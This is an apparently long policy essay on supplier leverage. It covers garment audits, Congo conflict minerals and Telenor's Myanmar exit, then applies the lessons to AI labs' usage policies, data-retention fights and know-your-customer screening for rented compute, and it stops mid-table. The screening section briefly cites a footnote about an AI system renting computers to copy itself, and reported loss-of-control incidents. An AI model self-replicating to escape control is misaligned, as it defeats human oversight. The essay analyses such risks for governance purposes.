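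Nike's own purchasing was also part of the problem. A factory can't plan properly if its buyer changes an order late or insists on an impossible delivery date. In the UN's terms, such a buyer may be contributing to the overtime that its own auditors then record as a violation. So a company that wants to change a supplier's conduct should first check whether its own demands are causing it.

*Improving Work Conditions in a Global Supply Chain*, a companion article, notes that working conditions varied between countries, partly with how capable the local labour inspectorate was. Pressure from a buyer seems to work better when the government also enforces labour law.

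### Conflict minerals and the cost of walking away

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo have long made money by taxing and extorting miners. In July 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which included a section on the region's gold and the "3Ts" (tin, tantalum and tungsten) used in phones and other electronics. It required regulators to make companies investigate and disclose whether these minerals in their products might have financed armed groups. Supporters hoped that buyers would push for clean supply chains and that the armed groups would lose income.

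The law still allowed companies to buy Congolese minerals, but many found it easier to avoid the whole region than to check individual mines. Congo's government banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. That April, a coalition of large electronics companies stopped buying 3T minerals from smelters that could not prove their supplies were conflict-free. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, describe the result as a de facto boycott. The boycott affected an industry that had supported an estimated 785,000 miners, although armed men controlled or regularly visited only about half of the mapped mines.

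Parker and colleagues tried to measure the effect on infant deaths. They compared villages inside the targeted zone and within 20 kilometres of a 3T mine with two other groups: villages near similar mines outside the zone, and villages inside the zone but far from any such mine. Death rates in these groups had followed similar trends before the law. They conservatively estimate that the policy raised deaths in the first year of life from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births in the affected villages. Deaths also rose near mines that armed groups had never controlled. The policy probably raised deaths by reducing incomes, since mothers seem to have cut back on health care and basics such as bed nets.

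This shocking number depends on mothers' memories in a 2013 survey, so it doesn't show whether the harm lasted. It also depends on a comparison with what would probably have happened otherwise. Infant deaths fell near 3T mines outside the zone, where miners benefited from rising world prices, and the estimate assumes that the targeted villages would have benefited too. The figure also includes the effects of the Congolese government's own ban, which Parker and colleagues think was probably a response to the American law. If they are wrong, Western buyers were responsible for less of the harm. But even a much smaller increase would be a serious harm from a policy meant to protect these people.

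The policy doesn't seem to have reduced the fighting enough to justify the harm it caused. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) compared more and less exposed areas of eastern Congo from 2004 to 2022 and found no overall reduction in violence. In exposed areas with an average number of gold mines, the likelihood of a violent event in a given month rose by 69%. In 3T areas, there was no measurable effect. The paper's explanation is that armed groups moved into gold, which is easy to carry and hard to trace.

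Advocates of the law claim that the reforms greatly reduced armed groups' involvement in tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, though not in gold, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and Conflict Minerals Reforms on Eastern Congo’s War*. This may well be true, and it is compatible with the less favourable findings, because an armed group that leaves a tin mine can take over a gold mine or extort money from nearby villages.

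Researchers also disagree about when to start measuring the law's effects. A 2024 study by Baik and colleagues started from 2014, when companies first had to file reports, and found that violence then fell in 3T areas and rose in gold areas. Rockmore and colleagues object that everyone had already reacted by then, so the study compared two periods after the change. This is a good objection to using the study to measure the law's overall effect. But the results might still help show whether 3T areas recovered once buyers had a way to certify mines and were no longer simply staying away.

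GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, also concludes that peace and security did not improve under the disclosure rule. It probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because Rockmore and colleagues work for the federal government and thank the official GAO lists as its contact. Experts they interviewed blamed new and shifting armed groups for some of the violence after 2017, but the result for gold areas holds when the data end in 2016.

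### Telenor's exit from Myanmar

Telenor, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power in February 2021. The army wanted records that would help it find its opponents. It also wanted Telenor to switch on equipment for intercepting calls in real time, which the company had already installed and tested. Telenor refused to switch on the equipment, but after the coup it met every request for historical customer data, which can show whom somebody called and where they were.

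When Telenor decided to leave, it considered handing back its licence, shutting down the network abruptly or selling the business, and judged that a sale would do the least damage, according to the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025). In July 2021 it announced a sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. The junta then insisted on a local majority owner, and the company that came forward, Shwe Byain Phyu, had close ties to the military. The sale went through in March 2022, and the new owners received the customer data and the interception equipment.

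SOMO, a Dutch research group, had complained to the contact point in July 2021 on behalf of 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar. The complainants wanted to stop the transfer of the data, but Telenor asked to postpone mediation because of the danger to its staff, and the talks began only after the sale. The complaint led Telenor to fund a study of digital risks in Myanmar. The complainants also proposed a fund of $180 million, or $10 per former customer, to help people at risk, but the parties never agreed on one.

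The contact point accepted that Telenor had faced terrible choices, but found that its due diligence fell short. Telenor had no exit plan before the coup. It did not thoroughly reassess the sale when the local owner became involved, and as far as the contact point knew, it put no human rights conditions in the contract with M1. It gave customers no real help to protect themselves against misuse of their records. The contact point objected in particular to a rule that always put employees' safety ahead of everyone else's.

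Telenor (2025) replied that an employer cannot give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk. It had said that staff could have faced execution for deleting data. It also pointed out that international standards formally included planning an exit before entering a country only from 2022 or 2023. It added that the contact point had left out information Telenor considered too dangerous to share.

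Telenor is surely right that it could not order a technician in Yangon to risk execution. The contact point has a stronger case about the years before the coup, when Telenor had more options. It could have stored less data, warned customers about what the records revealed, and joined other companies in resisting the authorities' demands, which were already growing. Telenor's leverage over the sale was greatest before it signed. Human rights conditions might have done little to restrain an owner friendly with the junta, but they would have given Telenor grounds to object when that owner appeared.

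The contact point could not establish whether Telenor's data led to any particular arrest, since the army had many sources, but courts may now have to. SOMO's *Telenor's role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar* describes a class action over records linked to at least 1,253 phone numbers, one of which belonged to an opposition politician whom the army later executed. A Norwegian court allowed the case to proceed in September 2026, and Telenor has appealed. The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026) reports that police searched Telenor's headquarters two days before that ruling, on suspicion that the company had aided crimes against humanity. Police are also investigating whether it broke sanctions by transferring the interception equipment. Telenor says no individual is under investigation.

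### What seems to make leverage work

Four conditions could explain why some of these efforts did better than others: few buyers or buyers acting together, independent inspection, a credible penalty, and payment or practical help for improvement.

| Case | Few buyers or joint action | Independent inspection | Credible penalty | Payment or help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social audits before 2013 | Some shared audits | Doubtful | Weak | Little | Missed the danger |
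| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes | Loss of many buyers at once | Some | Most defects repaired |
| Nike, monitoring alone | No | No | Loss of one large buyer | No | Limited |
| Nike, monitoring with help | No | No | Loss of one large buyer | Yes | Apparently much better |
| Conflict minerals | Yes | Little at first | Severe, but indiscriminate | Little | Lost income, no fall in violence |
| Telenor's sale | No | No | None after the sale | No | Data went to the new owners |

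A handful of cases can't prove that these are the right conditions, but they suggest that not every condition is always necessary. Nike's suppliers seem to have improved with the right help even without a coalition of buyers.

The conflict minerals case also suggests that a penalty can change conduct only if those who behave well can escape it, a condition that isn't on the list. The buyers acted together and the penalty was severe, but a miner could do nothing to avoid it. Even a mine free of armed groups lost its customers, at least until certification reached it. The Accord met this condition because a factory that made its repairs kept its orders.

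Shift suggests that persuasion may change behaviour more often than obligation does. The Nike research partly supports this, but the Accord suggests it has limits. Brands had been asking Bangladeshi factories to improve for years, but large-scale structural repairs began only when inspectors could put orders at risk.

### How far this applies to AI

The biggest difference is that a clothing brand pays its factories, while an AI lab is paid by its customers. A brand that drops a factory can spend the money at another one, but a lab that drops a customer loses that customer's money, possibly to a rival. This makes it harder for the lab to carry out its threat and gives it a reason not to look too closely at a customer who pays well.

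Only a few companies make the most capable models, so joint action should be possible. But the dating-app studio used several companies' models at once, and a ban by one didn't bind the others. Labs could agree to drop certain customers together, as the Accord's brands did with factories, though competition law in many countries restricts agreements between rivals not to deal with someone. Even then, open-weight models might give anyone who wants to avoid the rules a less traceable alternative, as gold did in Congo.

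Inspection is in some ways easier for an AI lab than for a factory inspector. The inspector sees a workplace on a day when the owner may have prepared for the visit, whereas a lab can check the requests passing through its servers all year. But like the auditors at Rana Plaza, a lab can inspect what it is used to inspecting while the danger is somewhere else, as it was in the dating case. The lab's inspection isn't independent either, because the lab sells to the customers it inspects. An outside body could do the checking, but unlike engineers measuring a building's columns, it would need access to private conversations.

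A lab can punish a customer within minutes by closing its account, but how much this hurts depends on the customer. A garment factory has an address, machinery and workers, so it can't easily reopen the next morning under another name. An established software company can't easily do so either, because it has contracts and a reputation to protect. A ban does little harm to a fraudster with a supply of throwaway accounts, who can switch to another one.

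Payment for improvement is the condition that AI companies have thought about least, perhaps because their customers pay them. A lab can't offer a deployer a better price for its goods, but it can offer discounts, engineering help or early access to new models in return for safer practices. Locke's findings suggest that this would work on deployers whose problem is incompetence. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives frightened patients bad advice because nobody has set it up to transfer them to a nurse. The lab would probably achieve more by helping to build that transfer than by sending a third warning. Such help would be wasted on the dating studio, which already understood its system and made its money from the deception.

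Labs should also check whether their own practices contribute to the careless deployment they penalise customers for, much as the brand's late order change led to overtime at its supplier. If a lab retires a model at short notice, its customers may have to release a replacement to the public before they have tested it properly. If it charges extra for safety features, some customers will go without them.

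Congo is a warning for labs and cloud providers that are tempted to deal with abuse by refusing to serve a whole country or industry. This is easy to do and to defend in public, but most of the customers it cuts off will have done nothing wrong, and the worst offenders may be the best at finding another supplier. Before doing this, a company should at least ask whether honest customers could prove they are honest at a reasonable cost, and who would be hurt if they couldn't.

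Telenor's experience raises a harder problem, because a government could seize the records that a lab uses to detect abuse. Keeping no records would protect users from the police but leave them exposed to abusers like the dating studio. A reasonable compromise might be to keep detailed records only for a short period and store them outside countries where the government is likely to misuse them. Cloud providers with data centres and staff in such countries have more to lose, and should decide how they will handle the data before they open there, while they can still choose not to enter.

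The garment cases apply most directly to a lab's dealings with its own compute suppliers. The lab is the buyer, often one of very few, and it can offer to pay more for better conduct. Like the clothing brands, it is also tempted to demand high standards and impossible delivery dates at the same time.

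## Building leverage into contracts and licences

A supplier usually has the most leverage over a customer before they sign a contract, because it can still refuse the sale and the customer can accept a condition without rebuilding a finished product. After signing, the supplier has only the leverage that its contract and technology give it. So before a lab writes its terms, it should work out how much a customer would mind losing the service and how likely the lab is to withdraw it.

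### A rough estimate of leverage

Five factors seem to matter most:

- what it would cost the customer to switch, including the time to rewrite and retest its software
- how many rivals could supply something good enough
- what the supplier can still control technically after the sale
- how much of the customer's use the supplier can see
- how much the supplier depends on the customer's money

To see how these combine, consider a customer that cares only about money. A harmful practice earns it G, and losing the service would cost it L. If p is the chance that the supplier notices the practice, and q is the chance that the supplier then cuts the customer off, the customer has a reason to stop when

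p × q × L > G

Switching costs and the number of rivals determine L, and visibility determines p. Technical control and dependence on revenue determine q, since a supplier may be unable or unwilling to cut a customer off.

A health insurer might use a model to decide claims. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, in effect since 12 November 2026, requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation before the insurer rejects a claim. In this example, skipping the review would save the insurer $2 million over the life of the contract, and moving to another model would cost it $10 million. If the lab has a 50% chance of noticing but only a 20% chance of then acting against such a good customer, the insurer's expected loss is $1 million, so it will keep skipping the review. If the lab becomes known for enforcing its terms and the chance of action rises to 50%, the expected loss rises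 to $2.5 million, and hiring reviewers becomes cheaper.

Nobody will know these numbers in practice. The estimate also leaves out customers who break a rule because they don't understand it or can't afford to follow it, and who need help more than threats. But it does show that a lab wastes effort by writing harsher penalties into its contracts when it has no way to notice a breach, because even a large penalty deters little if the chance of detection is close to zero.

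### The same model supplied in four ways

The insurer could get its model in at least four ways, and the lab's leverage differs a lot between them:

| | Hosted by the lab | Resold through a cloud platform | Copy on an isolated system | Open-weight download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | Low for a simple app, high for a complex one | Low for the model, high for the platform | High, after installation and security checks | Low, but nothing forces a switch |
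| Rival suppliers | Few for the best models | Few, but perhaps on the same platform | Probably fewer | Many |
| Technical control | The lab can stop any request | The lab and the platform can both stop requests | Updates, support and renewal | None over existing copies |
| Visibility | Prompts and answers, if the lab keeps them | Whatever the platform passes on | What the customer reports or an auditor finds | None |
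| Dependence on revenue | Slight for most customers, heavy for the largest | Spread across the platform's customers | Often heavy | None from the download itself |
| Likely leverage | Fairly high | Fairly high if the two companies cooperate | Moderate, but slow | Very low |

When the lab runs the model itself, it can refuse the insurer's next request and can see that the insurer is sending in thousands of claims and asking for decisions. But it can't see whether an employee reads the answer before the rejection letter goes out, because that happens in the insurer's office. So even in this arrangement, the lab may not be able to tell whether the insurer is breaking the rule.

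A lab that supplies its model through a cloud platform needs the platform's help to enforce its rules, and can make that help a condition of supply. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a support page on its most capable models, applies the same record-keeping rules wherever customers use those models, including on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Lushbinary's *Claude Fable 5 Data Retention*, a compliance guide for businesses, explains that Amazon's platform enforces the rule through a data-sharing setting. The platform also changes what the customer stands to lose. An insurer that keeps all its data with one cloud provider would find it painful to leave, but could drop the lab quite easily if the provider also sells rival labs' models. The provider may then have more leverage over the insurer than the lab does.

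Some customers want to run the model on air-gapped servers, which have no outside connection. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) reports that such servers have become vital to some large users. The lab can't see the requests or switch the model off remotely, but it has leverage because the customer's copy becomes outdated. Anthropic listed three successive versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026, so a customer with the June version would probably have wanted a newer one by the end of the year. The lab can ask for evidence of proper reviews before it supplies the upgrade. It can also sell a licence that lapses unless both sides renew it, though a sudden lapse would be dangerous in a hospital or a power station.

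With an open-weight download, the lab has almost nothing to withhold, so it has to rely on the licence.

### The OECD's ways to apply pressure

The OECD lists several ways for a company to use leverage over a business partner connected with harm. It doesn't rank them, but a supplier would normally start with the mildest. The supplier should also help the partner draw up a corrective action plan with deadlines and measurable targets, so that both sides know what would count as an improvement.

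The mildest form of leverage is to talk to the customer. The OECD suggests approaching operational staff, senior managers or the board. The choice matters because the engineer who connected the model to an insurer's claims system may know that nobody reviews the rejections, but only a senior manager can hire reviewers. A conversation is also the easiest way to find out whether the lab has misunderstood what the customer is doing.

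Contract terms are most effective when they are specific. A general promise to obey the lab's usage policy gives the lab a reason to terminate the contract after a breach, but doesn't help it discover one. A clause requiring the insurer to record who reviewed each rejection, and to supply a random sample of those records on request, would make detection more likely without giving the lab access to everyone's medical history.

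The commercial incentives the OECD describes, long-term contracts and future orders, seem to be ones a buyer would offer. A lab could adapt them into terms its customers would value, such as a fixed price for several years or a guaranteed share of computing power when it is scarce. Such terms also give customers more to lose by leaving, so they add to the lab's leverage later.

A lab can also approach regulators. An insurance regulator can usually demand files and impose fines, and an insurer can't switch to a rival regulator. But customers will tell a supplier less if they expect it to report them. A lab that wants to keep this option should say in its contract what it would disclose, to whom, and after how much warning.

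If none of this works, the supplier can warn that it may leave. The OECD allows the warning to be public or private. A private warning lets the customer change course without embarrassment, while a public one is more believable because it is harder for the supplier to take back. A lab that has never dropped a large customer will struggle to convince one with either kind of warning.

The OECD suggests that suppliers can restrict services that an already sold product depends on, such as support, updates or servers. This is probably the most useful tool against a customer with an isolated copy. But a lab that withholds a security fix from a hospital endangers patients. It would be better to withhold new features but keep supplying security fixes, and to write that distinction into the contract before a dispute arises.

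### Acting together without breaking competition law

The OECD says a company must comply with competition law when it uses or builds leverage, cooperates with others or ends a relationship. A company can ordinarily decide for itself whom to serve, though some countries restrict refusals by a dominant supplier. Competition law treats agreements between rivals differently from these individual decisions.

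Suppose three labs agree to cut off the insurer until it hires reviewers. The agreement would work because the insurer couldn't take its business from one lab to another, and a competition authority would be suspicious for the same reason. The labs might next make a similar agreement against a customer who had complained about prices, or a start-up that wanted to compete with them.

Labs can get some of the same effect in safer ways. Each lab can publish its own standard and enforce it independently. Labs can probably share technical signs of abuse, so long as they don't discuss which customers to drop or what to charge. They can also ask a government for a rule that binds them all, and the OECD mentions working through industry associations and governments.

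The OECD's idea of "control points" could also help. These are the few companies that many others depend on, such as chip makers and developers of general-purpose models. The OECD suggests that a company concentrate on whether its control points carry out their own due diligence, rather than investigate everyone in the chain. The company can require this due diligence in its contracts without any agreement with its rivals. If enough customers did so separately, a lab would face much the same pressure as it would from a coalition.

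### What a usage policy asks of customers

Anthropic revises its usage policy every year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the latest version on 8 October, five weeks before it took effect, and explained that most of the changes clarify existing rules. A new section combines restrictions on deceptive campaigns that were previously in separate rules on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The section bans bots that claim to be human, and bans building or selling tools for deceptive campaigns.

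Gathering the rules in one place gives a lab more leverage, because a customer can more easily dispute a rule that the lab has to assemble from four places. Anthropic had made a similar change in August 2025, when it acknowledged that its many exceptions for police use sometimes made it hard to tell what the company permitted.

The policy binds more than the company that pays. Anthropic applies it to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products with Claude inside. It also makes deployers responsible for what their AI agents do through other software. And it gives deployers several duties towards the people they serve:

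- A consumer chatbot has to disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface.
- In eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing, insurance and employment, a qualified person has to review the model's advice or decision about an individual, and the individual has to know that AI was involved.
- If the model can move machinery that might injure someone without human approval, a qualified person has to be able to stop the machine, and its safety limits have to work independently of the model.

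Some of these duties are much easier to check than others. Anyone can open an app and see whether it has a notice saying that users are talking to a chatbot. In the dating-app case, the lab could have acted on a missing notice even if it couldn't prove fraud from the conversations. The studio already hid things from app store reviewers and might have shown the lab a fake notice too, but it would have had to keep up that deception, which would have been further evidence against it if the lab discovered it.

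Anthropic's usage policy contains no right to audit a deployer's files, and Anthropic relies on its own monitoring to enforce it. An insurer's duty to have someone read each rejection therefore depends mostly on the insurer's honesty, unless its individual contract provides for inspection. An audit right seems worth negotiating with customers who decide thousands of people's claims, loans or tenancies, though auditing every small customer would be absurd. The Bangladesh Accord similarly needed return visits to check repairs.

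Anthropic allows some exceptions. Security and biology researchers can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic may also tailor the restrictions by contract for government customers, and its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of letting selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence. Such an exception helps the customer but weakens the lab's leverage, since other customers will ask why they can't have one.

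### The right to suspend

Anthropic's power to act against customers is far broader than its power to inspect them. It reserves the right to warn, slow down, limit, suspend or terminate a customer whom it only suspects of a violation. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from Anthropic's commercial terms dated 17 June 2025 that disclaims liability for any loss a suspension causes, including lost data and profits. The clause also lets Anthropic suspend a customer if a vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide the service. A compute supplier's decision could therefore lead Anthropic to suspend a customer such as an insurer, which would have little claim on anyone under that clause.

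Terms like these make it easier for the lab to act, so they raise the chance that it will, including when it is mistaken. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026 Anthropic suspended a company with more than 60 accounts, and the company complained that it could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic later restored the service, and the suspension appears to have been a false positive.

Mistakes like this weaken leverage over time. A company that fears losing its model without warning will keep a second supplier ready, and the threat of suspension then matters much less. A lab could avoid some of this by giving established customers notice and a quick appeal to a person, and suspending them instantly only when waiting would let somebody come to serious harm. It has less reason to wait before suspending a new account with no history.

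### Resellers and the customers behind them

Every company between the lab and the user makes these terms harder to enforce. Anthropic bans people from reselling Claude through unauthorised means, including services that route many customers' requests through a consumer subscription. It also bans customers from letting previously banned people use their accounts. Like OpenAI's prior-approval rule, these bans give the lab grounds to close a reseller's account, but they don't identify the people using it.

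Authorised resellers have more to lose, so the lab can ask more of them. The OECD recommends putting human rights and other conduct requirements in contracts with sales partners, training the partners in due diligence, and giving them a way to report risks. It also suggests tying the performance incentives of sales staff and partners to these requirements. This may be the most important suggestion, because a reseller whose staff earn commission on every sale has a good reason not to ask questions.

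A useful resale contract would probably also require the reseller to pass the usage policy on to its customers, forward complaints to the lab, and suspend a named customer when the lab gives a reason. It could let the reseller keep its customer list secret until there is a specific suspicion, since many resellers would resist handing over the whole list for fear that the lab would use it to sell to their customers directly. Checking who those customers are is a separate task, and cloud providers have the most experience with it.

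### Why customers don't want labs to keep records

How much a lab can see of its customers' activity also depends on whether it keeps records. Many business customers have negotiated "zero data retention", under which the lab deletes their prompts and the model's answers once it has processed them. The lab can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't review earlier ones.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so no single exchange reveals it. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the retention rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and customers could not opt out for either model.

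Customers objected, and many of their reasons were good. Some hold privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, and the law restricts who may see them. To let another company store their data, they have to tell all their own customers and change contracts. Others worried about their trade secrets. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported growing "paranoia" that labs might learn from their customers' intellectual property, though Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission.

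华尔街见闻's *反噬来了，英伟达限制使用 Anthropic 模型*, a Chinese news article on that report, says that Nvidia kept Fable for less sensitive work and moved its supply-chain monitoring to its own models. It also says that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton stopped staff from using the commercial version in security software it delivers to clients, and that a large American utility dropped a plan to test core grid infrastructure with the model. According to the article, Anthropic's own safety reports added to the alarm, because one described scanning about 481 million interactions. Anthropic published the figure to show how carefully it looked for misuse, but some customers took it as a measure of how much Anthropic could see.

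Here the customers had leverage over Anthropic, and the same estimate explains why. They were large, Anthropic wanted their money, and a rival was offering better terms. On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep the zero-retention option, and previewed a system for detecting misuse without reading customers' data. Axios contrasted the two companies in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own system and gave eligible customers zero retention in the meantime. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the retreat to pushback from businesses. By 23 November, business customers could keep the records on their own servers, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Anthropic softens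 its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

Both labs built something that may detect more than checking one request at a time, so this wasn't simply a defeat for safety. But Anthropic had decided it needed the records, and it gave up that position within three months under pressure from its customers and a competitor. A lab that tries to impose a burdensome condition alone should expect the same. I think this is a strong case for a common legal rule, since labs can't safely agree on one among themselves.

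### Who receives the warning

The two new systems are similar, but they differ on what the lab learns:

| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records sit | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | On the customer's systems or, in a planned option, on OpenAI's, under the customer's encryption keys |
| What automated checks cover | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions |
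| Who can investigate the details | The customer | The customer |
| What the lab's staff see | No review by Anthropic's staff required | The category and severity of the alert |

Both work well when the customer is the victim, but much less well when the customer is the wrongdoer. If a thief uses a bank's stolen password to plan a cyberattack, the bank wants to know at once, and its security team is the right one to investigate. But Anthropic says that flags go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there", so if the customer's own managers ordered the misuse, the warning goes to people who already know about it.

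OpenAI at least receives a signal it can use to decide on enforcement, but a label and a severity score don't show whether the customer is building a weapon or researching a vaccine. OpenAI lets the customer share more information to appeal or clear something up. An innocent customer will often do so, but a guilty one can stay silent. The lab's contract could require the customer to give a satisfactory explanation within a few days of a serious alert, perhaps to an independent reviewer with the right clearances, or lose access. This would penalise silence without requiring the lab to read anybody's files.

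Neither system would do much about the insurer. Anthropic's checks for signs of stolen passwords and for serious misuse, such as the development of cyber or biological weapons, and an unreviewed rejection letter looks like ordinary business. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the design feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. Those buyers knew a lot about banking secrecy, but someone whose claim a model had wrongly rejected might have asked for different safeguards.

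Anthropic's temporary zero-retention option covers a customer's own internal applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers, which puts a second company between the lab and the user. It also matters whether the lab can later withdraw what it has granted. Anthropic can modify or withdraw this option, including in response to misuse, whereas Palantir, a data-analysis company, wanted a promise that Anthropic could not revoke. Chinese reports differ on whether it got one. 华尔街见闻 describes Palantir as still withholding Fable from its own customers, while 钛媒体's *英伟达、Palantir等据报限制使用OpenAI和Anthropic最先进AI模型* says that Anthropic had already agreed.

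A customer with secrets to protect can reasonably ask a lab not to look at its activity without cause. But if the lab irrevocably promises not to look, it can't do so even when it has cause. It must then choose, often on thin evidence, between doing nothing and closing the account, its harshest penalty. Such a promise could also count against the lab under the UN Guiding Principles, which take into account what a company should have known.

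### What an open-weight licence can enforce

The developer of an open-weight model gives up almost all of this leverage, but its licence can still ban the same uses as a hosted model's policy. The OECD counts licences among the ways to reduce risk because the owner can take legal action against anyone who breaks the terms, but warns that this may be difficult for fully downloadable systems.

A developer that releases its model for anyone to download faces several obstacles to enforcing the licence. It has to learn of the misuse, usually from a victim or a journalist, because its own systems will not show it. It then has to establish that the product runs on its model, which somebody may have retrained, and find out who the user is. Next, it has to persuade a court with power over that user that the licence is binding and that the user broke it. Even if the developer wins, the court can order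 the user to stop, but no one can confirm that every copy is gone. The developer may also have trouble proving that it lost any money, since it gave the model away.

An open-weight licence matters more to a company with an address, lawyers and investors than to a fraudster abroad, who can ignore it. If the insurer in the earlier example were running an open-weight model whose licence required human review, its lawyers would probably notice the clause before its engineers did, and its auditors might ask about it. The licence can therefore have some effect on respectable companies, mostly without a lawsuit, but these companies were already the least likely to create fake nudes or run a dating fraud.

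The people harmed usually gain little directly from the licence, because they didn't sign it and in many countries can't sue to enforce it unless it gives them that right. A developer could include that right, but doing so would expose its own users to lawsuits, so I expect few would.

A cloud provider may still be able to act when a model's developer can't. Someone who runs a large model for many customers generally has to rent computing power, and a breach of the model's licence could give the cloud provider a reason to investigate. The developer can make this easier by publishing clear terms, naming a contact for complaints, and promptly telling the provider when it believes a customer is breaking the terms. This works only for models too large to run on a home computer.

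The developer's best opportunity to limit misuse is before it publishes the model's weights. The OECD describes a range of access, from fully closed to fully open, and suggests releasing a system gradually as evidence about its risks emerges. A developer could host the model itself for some months, see what people try to do with it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. It would lose some goodwill among programmers who want the files immediately, but it would learn which misuses are common while it can still do something about them.

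## Screening customers who rent computing power

A company that wants to rent thousands of advanced chips for several months usually has to negotiate with a cloud provider's sales staff, who at least check that it can pay. Since 2023, Microsoft and several researchers have wanted the US government to require providers to also check who owns the customer, what it plans to do with the chips, and whether it should have them. Banks call this know-your-customer (KYC) checking.

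### Whether cloud providers are control points

The case for putting this duty on cloud providers resembles the OECD's case for concentrating due diligence on control points, the few companies that many others depend on. The OECD also expects that control points already are, or soon will be, subject to regulation and audits. Regulation matters because anyone who relies on a control point's checks needs reason to believe it does them. The OECD's examples of control points include very large online platforms but not cloud providers.

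Cloud providers are few and widely used. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of a world market worth roughly $180 billion, according to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024). Cloud providers only partly meet the condition about regulation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that they already have legal duties concerning personal data, terrorist content and images of child sexual abuse. But these duties don't make them ask what an AI developer is building. They can also switch off a customer's machines but normally can't read what is on them. So a company further down the chain shouldn't assume that a big cloud provider has vetted everyone it hosts.

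### Borrowing from the banks

The most detailed early plan for such vetting came from two policy researchers, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted it to cover only customers who rent enough computing power to develop a frontier model. For those customers, the provider would:

1. Add up the computing power each customer has bought, using the hours it already bills for.
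2. Identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controls it or owns at least a quarter of it, and check the answers against official registers.
3. Ask in general terms what the computing power is for, and whether the customer will sublet any of it.
4. Watch for changes, such as a customer who said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.
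5. Report high-risk customers to the government. These might include companies under sanctions, companies with unexplained funding, and anyone ordering far more than today's leading models need.

The provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and then 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

A footnote mentions the possibility that the customer is an AI system trying to rent computers to copy itself onto. Requiring a real legal entity behind each large account would make this harder. The idea probably seemed remote to most readers in 2023, but Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) cites "loss-of-control incidents" from the previous six months as a reason for new laws.

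Banking also shows how customer screening can fail. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators didn't enforce the rule and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers then broke up deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring, which Congress made a crime. Others hid behind shell companies. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try both, and recommended substantial penalties for providers and rewards for whistleblowers.

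### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Providers could do more than identify customers. The 2024 paper, also led by Heim, compares cloud providers to airlines. An airline keeps its planes secure, records who is flying, checks passports and refuses to board some passengers. The paper proposes four similar roles for cloud providers.

As a securer, the provider protects the models on its machines from theft. Good providers can already stop opportunistic thieves if their customers are careful too, but probably not a determined foreign intelligence service. As a record keeper, the provider stores basic information about who used what, so that investigators can trace a dangerous model to its developer after an incident. It doesn't have to analyse these records or routinely send them to the government.

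Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to check whether customers' claims about themselves and their work are true. If a customer claims to be training several small models, for example, the provider looks for signs of one large one. The provider can enforce rules by slowing a customer's work, stopping a particular job or closing the account. It can't easily ban a particular model from all its machines, because it would have to look inside customers' files to recognise the model.

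Someone also has to check the cloud provider. Heim and colleagues warn that when a provider and an AI developer belong to the same company, or depend on each other financially, both gain from rapid progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude in false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny in these cases and suggest that governments might license providers. The problem has grown since they wrote, because SpaceX now both develops models and rents computing power to rival labs.

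### What a provider can tell without reading anything

Providers collect a good deal of technical information to send bills and keep their machines working. It becomes more revealing as it gets closer to the chip, but never shows what a model is for:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it suggests | How a customer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | False identities and shell companies |
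| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done | Very difficult |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether many machines are working on one job | Change the pattern, probably losing speed |
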